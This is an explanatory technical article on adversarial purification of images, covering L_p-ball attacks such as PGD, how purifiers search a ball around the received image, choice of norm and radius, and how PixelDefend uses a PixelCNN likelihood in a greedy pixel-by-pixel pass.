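# Purifying adversarial images by searching an L_p ball around the input

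## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what does it mean to purify an image?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier label the image wrongly. A person usually cannot see the change, or barely can. Adversarial purification defends against this by using a separate procedure, the purifier, to alter the received image and try to undo the perturbation before the classifier labels it. One family of purifiers searches the images within a small fixed distance of the received image for the one that scores as cleanest.

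### Images, classifiers and the attacker's problem

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, describe a classifier as a function f that takes a vector of pixel values x and returns one of k class labels. Most of the work on purification uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 of the images reserved for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 at every position, so it is a vector of 3,072 numbers. From here on, "pixel" means one of these numbers.

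Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce a loss, written L, which measures how badly the classifier's output fits the correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to increase the loss.

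Small random changes to an image do little harm to a network's accuracy. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested an ordinary network that labelled 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adding random noise of up to 8 levels to every pixel lowered its accuracy to 87%. Changes of up to 8 levels computed from the network's own loss lowered it to 0%.

Formally, the attacker starts from a clean image x with label y and solves

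maximise L(f(x′), y) over all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε_a

where ‖x′ − x‖_p is the distance between the two images under some norm and ε_a is the attack budget. The images that satisfy the constraint form an L_p ball of radius ε_a around x. Pixel values must also stay in their valid range. The attack succeeds once any label other than y comes out on top, so the loss is only a means to that end.

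The subscript p determines how distance is measured. The L_p distance between two images is found by raising each pixel's absolute change to the power p, adding up the results and taking the p-th root. For example, suppose an attack changes a grey image of three pixels from (100, 150, 200) to (102, 147, 206). The changes are +2, −3 and +6. The L_1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. The L_2 distance is the Euclidean length, √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the L_infinity distance is simply the largest absolute change, 6. This perturbation is therefore within a budget of 6 under the L_infinity norm, but exceeds it under the other two.

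### One step of projected gradient descent

The attacker cannot try every image in the ball, so the standard attack climbs the loss step by step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack against which to test a defence. For the L_infinity norm, each step replaces the current image x′ by

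clip(x′ + α · sign(∇L))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and α is the step size.

Suppose an attack on the earlier clean image (100, 150, 200), with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, has reached (107, 149, 195). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss by backpropagation, as in training, but carries the calculation through to the pixels and gets, say, (0.7, −0.01, 0.2). Raising the first and third pixels would therefore increase the loss, and lowering the second would increase it very slightly. The attacker keeps only the signs, (+1, −1, +1), so a pixel with a gradient of 0.01 moves as far as one with 0.7. Moving each pixel by 2 in its direction gives (109, 147, 197). The first pixel is now 9 away from its clean value, which exceeds the budget, so clipping brings it back to 108. The other two are within the budget, so the step ends at (108, 147, 197).

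Clipping here is a projection, meaning that it moves a point to the nearest point of the ball, and the method is named after this operation. Other norms give the ball a different shape and need a different projection formula. The attack starts at a random point in the ball and repeats the step a fixed number of times. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps when training on CIFAR-10 and 20 for their hardest test.

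PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points on each of a few test images. The peaks it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that an attack that uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher peaks could exist. Their experiments used plain classifiers with usable gradients, and putting a purifier in front of the classifier can make those gradients unusable.

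### The defender's search

The defender receives an image z and does not know whether anyone has tampered with it. A purifier of the kind described here solves the mirror image of the attacker's problem:

minimise S(x*) over all images x* with ‖x* − z‖_p ≤ ε_d, then return the label f(x*)

S is a score that should be low for clean images and high for attacked ones, and ε_d is the purification radius. Song and colleagues first stated the search in this form. They scored an image by its probability under a generative model of the training data, and maximised that probability within an L_infinity ball. They kept the ball small so that the purified image would still show the same object as the received one.

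PGD can solve both problems, but purification reverses the sign of the step and centres the ball on z. The attacker knows x and the true label y, so it can directly increase the loss that determines the outcome. The defender knows neither and can't compute that loss, so it has to minimize S instead. A purifier can therefore only be as good as the link between a low S and a correct label. Where a low S doesn't correspond to a correct label, the search may find the exact minimum of S and still return an image that the classifier gets wrong.

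Defences of this type differ mainly in their score, solver and radius. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* and found both hand-written and learned scores, many of them computed by an extra network beside the classifier. The solvers they examined took between 1 and 40 gradient steps. *TARO* (2026) also treats purification as an optimisation at test time, and guides it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise.

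### The alternative: changing the classifier

The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which changes the classifier instead of the image. Mądry and colleagues look for the parameters that minimise the average, over the training images, of the maximum loss within the ball around each image. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch of images and then updates the parameters on the attacked versions. On CIFAR-10, training with L_infinity attacks of up to 8 levels produced a network with 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same type of network after ordinary training.

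Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation and data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with the usual 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one, and they trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images. *FPT-Noise* (2025) proposes a test-time defence for vision-language models because adversarial training takes a long time, needs a lot of data and reduces accuracy on clean images.

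A purifier protects a classifier without retraining it. Song and colleagues pointed out that theirs could protect a classifier already in use, because it processes the image before classification and leaves the classifier's parameters unchanged. It needs no knowledge of the attack method, and a defender can combine it with an adversarially trained classifier. Purifiers are not fully independent of the attack, though, because somebody must choose ε_d, which takes at least a guess at how large a perturbation the attacker can make, and some later purifiers, as *TARO* notes, rely on a model trained on examples of attacks. A purifier also shifts the extra computation from training to use. The seven purifiers that Croce and colleagues timed in 2022 made classification between 4 and 518 times slower than running the protected classifier alone.

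### How researchers measure a defence

Defences are evaluated on clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the system labels correctly. The defender cannot tell which images are attacked, so the simplest design purifies all of them, and a purifier that damages clean images makes the system less accurate when there is no attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still labels correctly under attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines an ideal version in which an image counts only if the classifier is right for every perturbation within the budget. Computing that figure exactly is intractable, even for networks with a single layer.

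Researchers instead report the accuracy that remains after a particular attack. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed. For example, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20, so its true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%.

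A robust accuracy also means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, may do and knows. The attacks discussed here aim for any wrong label, and the norm and budget limit how they may change the image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. An attack under this assumption is called a white-box attack. When the defence is a purifier, the attacker has access to the classifier, the purifier and any extra networks. The defender may keep secret only random numbers drawn afresh for each image, since an attacker cannot learn those in advance.

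Knowing about a defence helps an attacker only if the attack uses that knowledge. An adaptive attack is designed around the particular defence and targets the whole system. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which presents another purification method, tests it against both a non-adaptive and an adaptive attacker. The first, weaker attacker uses a transfer attack, running 20 steps of PGD on the classifier alone and then submitting the result to the full system. The stronger attacker takes the purifier into account, using an approximate gradient where the true one is hard to get (BPDA) and averaging over many runs where the purifier is random (EOT). Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that supports no claim of security.

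The usual test uses CIFAR-10 images and an L_infinity budget of ε_a = 8/255. Pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so this budget allows a change of 8 on the original 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted this budget from earlier work, along with 0.5 for the L_2 norm, because changes this small should never alter what an image shows. Using the same budget makes results comparable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses 8/255 by default, and reports results under AutoAttack, the fixed sequence of four attacks that RobustBench relies on.

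*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors spot nearly all of the attacked images, and that results on such small images do not carry over to larger ones. This setting also assumes that an attack leaves an image's correct label unchanged, which is doubtful. In a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people agree with the original label on only about 90% of images attacked to fool their best model, because the rest no longer look like their class. The model itself reached 74% accuracy under attack, a record at the time. Carlini and colleagues accept that L_p balls match real threats poorly, but defend their use because a system that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail broader ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*,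 call even robustness to L_p-bounded perturbations "largely unsolved".

RobustBench also does not accept purifiers, because its rules exclude any classifier that runs an optimisation loop at inference. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, and these defences have often made gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. AutoAttack's results on purifiers are therefore unreliable. The evidence for each purifier's robustness depends on how well someone has designed an attack specifically for it, and that person is often the purifier's inventor.

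## What do the choice of norm and the size of the ball do to the search?

A purifier can only return an image from the ball around the received image, so the norm and the radius ε_d limit both how much of an attack the search can undo and how much damage the search can add.

### What the ball contains

Suppose the attacker and the defender use the same norm, and the attacker has moved the clean image x a distance of at most ε_a to z. The defender searches a ball of radius ε_d around z. If ε_d is at least ε_a, this ball contains x. If ε_d is smaller, some attacks leave x outside the ball.

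The ball also contains images that are further from x than z is. By the triangle inequality, the purified image x* satisfies

‖x* − x‖_p ≤ ‖x* − z‖_p + ‖z − x‖_p ≤ ε_d + ε_a

With an attack budget of 8/255 and a purification radius of 16/255, the purified image can be up to 24/255 from the clean one. A pixel with a clean value of 100 could rise to 108 in the attack and to 124 in the purification. This happens only if the purifier keeps moving in the attack's direction. A search that undoes the attack ends much closer to the clean image, but the constraint alone does not make either outcome more likely.

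Even when the ball contains the clean image x, the search may not return it. An exact search returns the image x* with the lowest score in the ball, so S(x*) ≤ S(x). Unless x has the lowest score, x* is a different image, which the classifier may or may not label correctly.

In *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) point out that recovering x is an underdetermined problem, since different clean images can lead to the same attacked image. In the extreme, an attacker with an L_infinity budget of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the defender could not tell what the original was. Shi and colleagues therefore settle for any nearby image that the classifier labels correctly. They replace the unknown label with a score and the unknown ε_a with an estimated radius.

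### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each "image" is a single number. Images of class A cluster around −1 and images of class B around +1, so the probability density has two bell-shaped peaks, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A's peak is twice as high as B's. The purifier searches for the point of highest density within its radius. The classifier labels everything below 0.6 as A, although a sensible boundary would be near 0. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 moves a clean B image from +1 to 0.5, where the classifier labels it A.

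With a radius of 0.05, the purifier searches from 0.45 to 0.55. The density rises towards B's peak across this interval, so the search returns 0.55, which is still misclassified. With a radius of 0.5, the search covers 0 to 1 and finds B's peak at 1.0, which the classifier labels B. With a radius of 1.5, the interval runs from −1 to 2 and contains both peaks. A's peak is higher, so the search returns −1 and the label is wrong again. The purified image is then 2.0 away from the clean one, which equals ε_a + ε_d.

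In this example, any radius from just over 0.1 to about 1.38 gives the right label. At 0.2, the search returns 0.7, which is on the correct side of the boundary, although the ball does not contain the clean image. Above about 1.38, the ball reaches far enough up the side of A's peak to include a density higher than B's maximum, so the search returns a point with the wrong label. Containing the clean image is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct label. The range of radii that work depends on where the classifier errs and how far away the nearest higher peak is, and the defender usually knows neither. Song and colleagues describe the same failure for real images, where if ε_d is far too large, the purifier turns every image into the mode image (the most probable image), and the classifier gets most of them wrong.

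So far the search has been exact. Now suppose the density model has a small error, a false peak at 0.55 that is 0.02 wide and a hundredth as high as B's. An exact search with a radius of 0.5 compares all the points from 0 to 1 and still returns 1.0. A local search that starts at 0.5 and climbs in small steps stops at 0.55, where the density falls on both sides and the label is wrong. It misses the clean image at 1.0, even though that is the best point in the ball. With steps of 0.2, it would have skipped the false peak, landed on 0.7 and continued to 1.0.

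Purifiers for real images have to search locally, and they run into this problem. Song and colleagues found that a standard gradient-based optimiser, applied to their likelihood score, lowered the image's probability from most random starting points in the ball. *PurSAMERE* attributes the false minima of its score to errors in the learned model. Shi and colleagues found that a few large steps worked better than many small ones, which could leave the search stuck in a local minimum next to the attacked image. On CIFAR-10 their purifier takes five steps of 4/255, so it can't move a pixel by more than 20/255 however large the ball is. Large steps are imprecise and leave some noise behind, so Shi and colleagues train the classifier on noisy images to compensate.

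### The shape of the ball

An L_infinity ball is a cube. At a corner of the cube with radius 8/255, all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image have changed by 8/255. The L_2 length of that change is (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.74, and its L_1 length is (8/255) × 3072, or about 96. The radii used for L_2 and L_1 balls are usually much smaller. RobustBench uses 0.5 for L_2, while *PurSAMERE* uses 1 for L_2 and 12 for L_1. The table shows the changes each ball allows, with individual values on a scale from 0 to 255.

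| Ball | Largest change to one value | Largest equal change to all values | Greatest L_2 length | Greatest L_1 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity, 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels | 1.74 | 96 |
| L_2, 0.5 | 127 levels | 2.3 levels | 0.5 | 28 |
| L_2, 1 | 255 levels | 4.6 levels | 1 | 55 |
| L_1, 12 | 255 levels | 1 level | 3.5 | 12 |

An attacker with an L_1 budget of 12 can change twelve values from black to full brightness, enough to repaint four pixels completely. Spread over the whole image, the same budget changes each value by barely one level. By contrast, an L_infinity search can adjust every value a little but cannot remove a single bright dot.

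The norm also changes the direction of each step. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains that an attack's step follows the gradient under the L_2 norm and only the gradient's signs under L_infinity. With the gradient (0.7, −0.01, 0.2) from the earlier PGD example, an L_2 step moves the first pixel 70 times as far as the second. Under L_1, the steepest step changes only the first pixel. A purifier reverses the direction but distributes its changes across the pixels in the same way.

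The projection back into the ball also depends on the norm. Suppose the current image differs from z by (+2, −3, +6), the change measured earlier. This change has length 6 under L_infinity, 7 under L_2 and 11 under L_1.

- **L_infinity:** clip each change, as in PGD. With a radius of 4, the result is (+2, −3, +4).
- **L_2:** if the change is too long, multiply all of it by ε_d divided by its length. A radius of 3.5 halves it to (+1, −1.5, +3).
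- **L_1:** shrink every change towards zero by the same amount λ, stopping at zero, and choose λ so that the remaining sizes add up to ε_d. With a radius of 5, λ is 2 and the result is (0, −1, +4).

The L_1 rule, known as soft thresholding, removes small changes altogether, which is why L_1 searches tend to leave most of the image alone.

Under L_infinity, a second clip keeps the pixel values in their valid range, and the result is still the nearest permitted image. Under the other two norms, clipping afterwards gives a permitted image but not always the nearest one. For L_1, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, satisfy both constraints at once by replacing the proposed change v_i at each pixel with

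clip(sign(v_i) · max(|v_i| − λ, 0), l_i, u_i)

where l_i and u_i are the lowest and highest changes that the pixel may undergo. They find λ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

Shirian and colleagues developed this projection for attacks that also limit how far any single value may change. Enforcing the limit after every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attack's success than clipping the finished perturbation. Clipping at the end discards part of the change, while an attack that meets the limit at every step can use that part of its budget elsewhere. A purifier should benefit from projecting at every step for the same reason.

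### When attacker and defender use different norms

The defender doesn't choose the attacker's norm. If it differs from the defender's, the ball is certain to contain the clean image only if ε_d is at least as large as the greatest length, in the defender's norm, of any change the attacker may make. An L_2 search therefore needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every L_infinity attack of 8/255. An L_infinity search needs a much larger ball to cover every L_2 attack of 0.5. Its radius must be 0.5, which lets every value in the image change by up to 127 levels, and a ball that large contains pictures of almost anything.

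*PurSAMERE* tests a single L_2 ball of radius 3 against attacks in all three norms. The ball is large enough to contain the clean image after any L_infinity attack of 8/255 or L_2 attack of 1. An L_1 attack of 12 can leave the clean image outside the ball, since changing twelve values by the full range produces an L_2 distance of about 3.5. On 1,000 test images, under a 200-step attack that took the purifier into account, robust accuracy was 67.9% for L_infinity, 66.9% for L_1 and 63.9% for L_2. Accuracy was lowest for L_2, where the ball always contains the clean image, so containment evidently wasn't what limited this defence.

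L_1 attacks also don't have to be so concentrated. Shirian and colleagues ran three L_1 attacks on ordinarily trained classifiers, giving 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, and then limited how far any single value could change. In every combination, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success (median 97%) under a limit that ranged from 2/255 to 32/255, depending on the combination. Their L_1 budget on CIFAR-10 was 4, so an attack limited to 32/255 per value has an L_2 length of at most 0.71. An L_infinity ball of radius 32/255 around the attacked image would also contain the clean image. Results were less consistent for adversarially trained classifiers.

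L_1 attacks can spread their changes across many pixels, but an attacker who knows the defender uses an L_infinity purifier has good reason to concentrate them on a few. The purifier can't fully undo a change to a pixel if doing so takes more than ε_d. A fair test of an L_infinity purifier against L_1 attacks should therefore not limit how much each pixel can change.

Shi and colleagues found that an L_infinity purifier worked surprisingly well against L_2 attacks. One version of their defence had 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L_infinity PGD at 8/255, but 74% and 75% under two L_2 attacks with a budget of 2. An adversarially trained network of the same type scored 42% under PGD and only 3% and 26% under the L_2 attacks. They concluded that the L_infinity bound limits the purifier's changes but doesn't restrict the defence to L_infinity attacks. The comparison favours the purifier, though,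 because both L_2 attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, look for the smallest change that alters the label. They therefore tend to stop just across the classifier's boundary, where a small change may be enough to bring the image back. Neither attack took the purifier into account.

### Distance and meaning

Song and colleagues kept their ball small because they assumed that images close to z show the same thing as z, but L_p distance is only a rough measure of what people see. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a goldfinch photograph from the ImageNet collection and two altered versions, both at an L_2 distance of 19 from the original. One has random noise too faint to notice, and the other has a pineapple in place of the bird.

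Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for any image x, every image of the same class is closer to x than any image of another class. Building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could classify every new image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest. So no choice of norm can remove the problem entirely.

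Some norms may suit some datasets better than others. In the lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest pairs of different digits in MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Excluding 1s, the closest pair under L_1 was a 7 and a 9, separated by 19.9 in L_1 and 3.21 in L_2. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives much larger distances, about 235 and 8.4, even though the digit usually remains readable. Under L_infinity, the changed digit is only 0.3 from its original, while the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart, nearly the maximum. Goodfellow cautions that other examples can favour L_1, and that an L_infinity limit permits relatively large changes in the other norms.

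The pairs in Goodfellow's slides make L_infinity look safer than it is, because they compare only images already in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues constructed new images. Their algorithm took a digit, lined it up with a similar image of another class and moved it towards that image within an L_infinity limit. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.3, a standard attack budget on MNIST, 21% of the altered digits succeeded, and with 0.4, 37% did. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand, the figures rose to 26% and 88%.

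According to earlier work cited by Tramèr and colleagues, L_infinity changes of 25/255 on CIFAR-10 can reliably mislead human labellers, and changes of 32/255 are enough to blend one class into another. An attack of 8/255 followed by purification within 16/255 can produce a total change of 24/255, just under 25/255. Song and colleagues also used their radius of 16/255 against attacks of 16/255, where the total can reach 32/255. These are worst cases, since random changes of the same size mean nothing to people and a purifier isn't designed to draw a different object. But a likelihood score favours typical images, and in a large enough ball the most typical image may belong to another class.

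A purifier can also fail by undoing a change that matters. If a small alteration makes people see a 5 instead of a 3, a search with a large radius may turn it back into a 3. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of excessive invariance in a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under any L_infinity change of up to 0.4. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 63% of the images that their algorithm had altered and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was correct, but it was based on the original labels, even for images where people no longer saw the original digit. A purifier with a large radius may have high robust accuracy for the same reason.

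### How authors choose the radius

Song and colleagues chose a radius that overestimates the expected attack but keeps accuracy on clean images high. On CIFAR-10, they used 16/255 against attacks of 2/255, 8/255 and 16/255, the last of which equals the radius. On Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, they used 32/255 against attacks of 8/255 and 25/255. On each dataset, they kept the same radius for every attack to show that the defence does not require knowing the exact attack budget. The larger radius lowered their main network's clean accuracy on Fashion MNIST from 93% to 88%. In a variant, they set the radius to zero for images to which the model already assigns a high enough probability.

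The hedge defence of Wu and colleagues, which Croce and colleagues re-implemented and attacked, searches an L_infinity ball of radius 8/255, the same as the attack budget in the tests. A ball of this size is just large enough to contain the clean image, but the defender must guess the attack budget correctly to choose it.

Shi and colleagues choose a radius for each image by purifying the image at a range of radii (eleven in the version that Croce and colleagues examined) and keeping the smallest radius that minimises the score. They expect the score to fall as the ball grows and level off once the search has removed the perturbation. Averaged over many images, the score levelled off slightly beyond the true ε_a, and slightly overestimating ε_a helped accuracy.

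To measure how much a better choice of radius could help, Shi and colleagues also tested an oracle that used the true label to pick the best radius for each image. For the version of their defence that reached 51.4% accuracy under PGD, the oracle raised that figure to 62.3% and clean accuracy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Part of this gain comes from having several attempts and keeping a correct one. With a different score, based on predicting how far an image has been rotated, the oracle raised accuracy under PGD only from 38.5% to 39.4%, because the search often found no correctly classified image at any of the radii.

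Choosing the radius from the image has another weakness because the attacker controls the image. An attacker who can give z a low score can make the purifier search a small ball, or not search at all.

*PurSAMERE* uses an L_2 radius of 2 to 3, which is two to three times its L_2 attack budget of 1. The margin is much smaller for the L_infinity attack, whose L_2 length can reach 1.74. The table gives the method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three radii, under 20-step L_infinity attacks of size 8/255.

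| Purification radius (L_2) | Clean images | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack that takes the purifier into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The smallest radius performs best on clean images and against the weaker attack, but worst by 21 points against the stronger attack. A defender who tuned the radius on transfer attacks would therefore have picked the wrong one.

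Some of the improvement at larger radii may come from how the defence was tested. The classifier had trained on images purified with a radius of 3, which could favour that setting. The stronger attack computes its gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged, an approximation that probably gets worse as the purifier moves the image further. A larger radius may therefore weaken the attack as well as strengthen the defence, and these figures don't show how much each effect contributes.

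## How does PixelDefend look for the most probable image in the ball?

Song and colleagues released the purifier PixelDefend in 2017 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. PixelDefend scores an image by its probability under a PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. It goes through the received image once, pixel by pixel, and changes each pixel to its most probable value within the purification radius.

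### The hypothesis

Song and colleagues guessed that adversarial images fool classifiers because, although they are close to clean images, they mostly lie where the distribution behind the training images has low probability. A classifier has had few or no training examples from these regions, so its labels there are unreliable. Song and colleagues compared this to training a network on MNIST digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

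The hypothesis would also explain why an attack computed on one classifier often fools another, because classifiers trained on the same images lack examples from the same regions. The hypothesis suggests a defence too. If low probability causes the errors, moving an image back to a more probable region should remove them, whatever the attack was.

### How a PixelCNN scores an image

Testing the hypothesis requires an estimate of an image's probability. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the PixelCNN for this purpose. It puts the pixels in a fixed order and writes the probability of the whole image as a product:

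p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The network goes row by row from the top left corner, and at each position it predicts red first, then green, then blue. At each step, it uses a softmax to output 256 probabilities that add up to 1, one for each possible value. To keep a prediction from depending on later pixels, the network multiplies some of its filter weights by zero, which *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) calls masking.

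Scoring an existing image is fast because all the pixels are already there, so the network can compute every factor in parallel. Generation is slower because each new pixel has to be fed back into the network before the network can predict the next one.

The product of 3,072 probabilities is tiny, so researchers report its negative base-2 logarithm divided by the number of pixels, in bits per dimension. Lower values mean more probable images. If three pixels have probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, their product is 1/512, which is 9 bits in total or 3 bits per dimension. A model that gave all 256 values the same probability would score every image at 8 bits per dimension. The PixelCNN that Song and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 images gave the clean test images an average of 3.0.

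Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to very large differences in probability. An increase of 0.01 bits per dimension makes a CIFAR-10 image more than a billion times less probable, because the image's probability is a product of 3,072 factors. Song and colleagues write that adversarial images typically have likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, but a gap of that size could in principle reflect a very slight change per pixel.

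The likelihood also depends mostly on local detail. In *PixelCNN++*, Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) trained a model that predicted each pixel using only pixels up to 8 rows above and 7 columns to the side. It scored 3.03 bits on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.92 for their best model, but the images it generated had no coherent overall structure. Such a score should be sensitive to the fine-grained pattern that an attack adds, but it contains much less information about which object the image shows.

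### The evidence from likelihoods

Song and colleagues attacked a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, in five ways with a budget of 8/255:

- random noise
- FGSM, a single step along the signs of the gradient
- BIM, which is PGD without the random start, run for 10 steps of 1/255
- DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which minimise the size of the change

All five lowered the images' likelihoods, although the PixelCNN had never seen an attacked image and had no information about the ResNet.

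To turn the likelihood into a test for a single image, Song and colleagues ranked it among the training images. If T of the N training images are no more probable than the received image, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are no more probable than the received image, the p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. An image from the same distribution as the training set is equally likely to have any rank among the training images, so its p-value should be uniform between 0 and 1. The p-values of clean test images were almost uniform, while those of images altered by random noise, FGSM and BIM were concentrated near zero. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which make smaller perturbations, produced a weaker but still clear deviation from uniformity.

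The results for random noise fit the hypothesis poorly, because they show that an image can be very improbable without fooling the classifier. Only 175 of the 10,000 clean test images scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 9,874 of the noisy ones, yet the ResNet labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly.

Song and colleagues reply that resistance to noise comes from the way ordinary networks are built, and that the training data does not guarantee it. As an example, they describe a classifier that copies the ResNet for images below 4.5 bits and picks a random label for the rest. By their calculation, it would be 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. This proves that a classifier can do well on clean images and fail on improbable ones, but not that low probability is why real classifiers fail on adversarial images. Random noise and attacks both lower the likelihood,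 so a low likelihood is better evidence that something has altered an image than that the classifier will mislabel it.

The hypothesis is hard to test on natural images, as *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) points out, and some researchers have used synthetic data instead. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), every data point lies on a sphere, and the attack rescales the point to its original length after each PGD step so that it always stays among legitimate points of the same class. The attack still found errors, so adversarial examples can also occur where the data is dense. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that an idealised model cannot have such examples if it captures all the relevant invariances of the data, such as the rotations of a sphere. Ordinary networks have no such guarantee, and *Understanding Adversarial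 Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) concludes that the hypothesis is at best an incomplete explanation.

The likelihood estimate can be misleading too. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) trained Glow, a different kind of generative model, on CIFAR-10 and then used it to score photographs of house numbers. The house numbers scored about one bit per dimension more probable than CIFAR-10's own test images, even though Song and colleagues had used house numbers to illustrate unfamiliar data. The problem varies between models. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) compared face photographs with CIFAR images and found that their likelihoods overlapped less under a PixelCNN than under Glow.

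### Why an exact search is out of reach

PixelDefend uses −log p as the score S in the general purification problem, so an exact search would return the most probable image in the L_infinity ball. On CIFAR-10 the radius is 16/255, so each colour value of a pixel has up to 33 permitted settings and the ball contains up to 33^3072 images, too many to check one by one. The defender also cannot optimise the pixels separately, because each one affects the predictions for the pixels after it.

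Song and colleagues first tried L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based optimiser for problems in which every variable has a lower and an upper limit, as each pixel value does in an L_infinity ball. They attacked the first 10 CIFAR-10 test images with FGSM at 8/255 and ran the optimiser on each from 100 random starting points in the ball. Most of the 1,000 runs failed to make the attacked image more probable, and many made it less probable. They attribute this to the rugged shape of the PixelCNN's likelihood.

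The softmax may be part of the cause, because it treats the 256 values as separate categories and its form doesn't make 128 any closer to 127 than to 3. Salimans and colleagues had replaced it with a smooth distribution over brightness, partly for this reason, but Song and colleagues put the softmax back when they adapted the PixelCNN++ code.

### The greedy pass

PixelDefend instead borrows the procedure for generating images from a PixelCNN and restricts it to the ball. It starts with a copy of the received image and visits the pixels in the PixelCNN's order. At each pixel it does the following:

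1. Work out the permitted range, which runs from ε_d below the received value to ε_d above it, cut off at 0 and 255.
2. Run the PixelCNN on the current copy to get the probabilities of the 256 values, given the earlier pixels.
3. Replace the pixel with the most probable value in the range.

Suppose a pixel's received value is 100 and ε_d is 16, so the permitted range is 84 to 116. Given the new values of the earlier pixels, the PixelCNN assigns a probability of 0.09 to 120, 0.05 to 97 and less than 0.05 to every other value. The value 120 is out of range, so the pixel becomes 97. The next prediction uses 97 in place of 100. A received value of 250 would have a range of 234 to 255, because pixel values stop at 255.

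The received value, 100, only determines the range. The search picks the most probable value in that range regardless of how close it is to 100, so it could pick 84 or 116. Later pixels don't affect the choice, although they contain information about the clean value.

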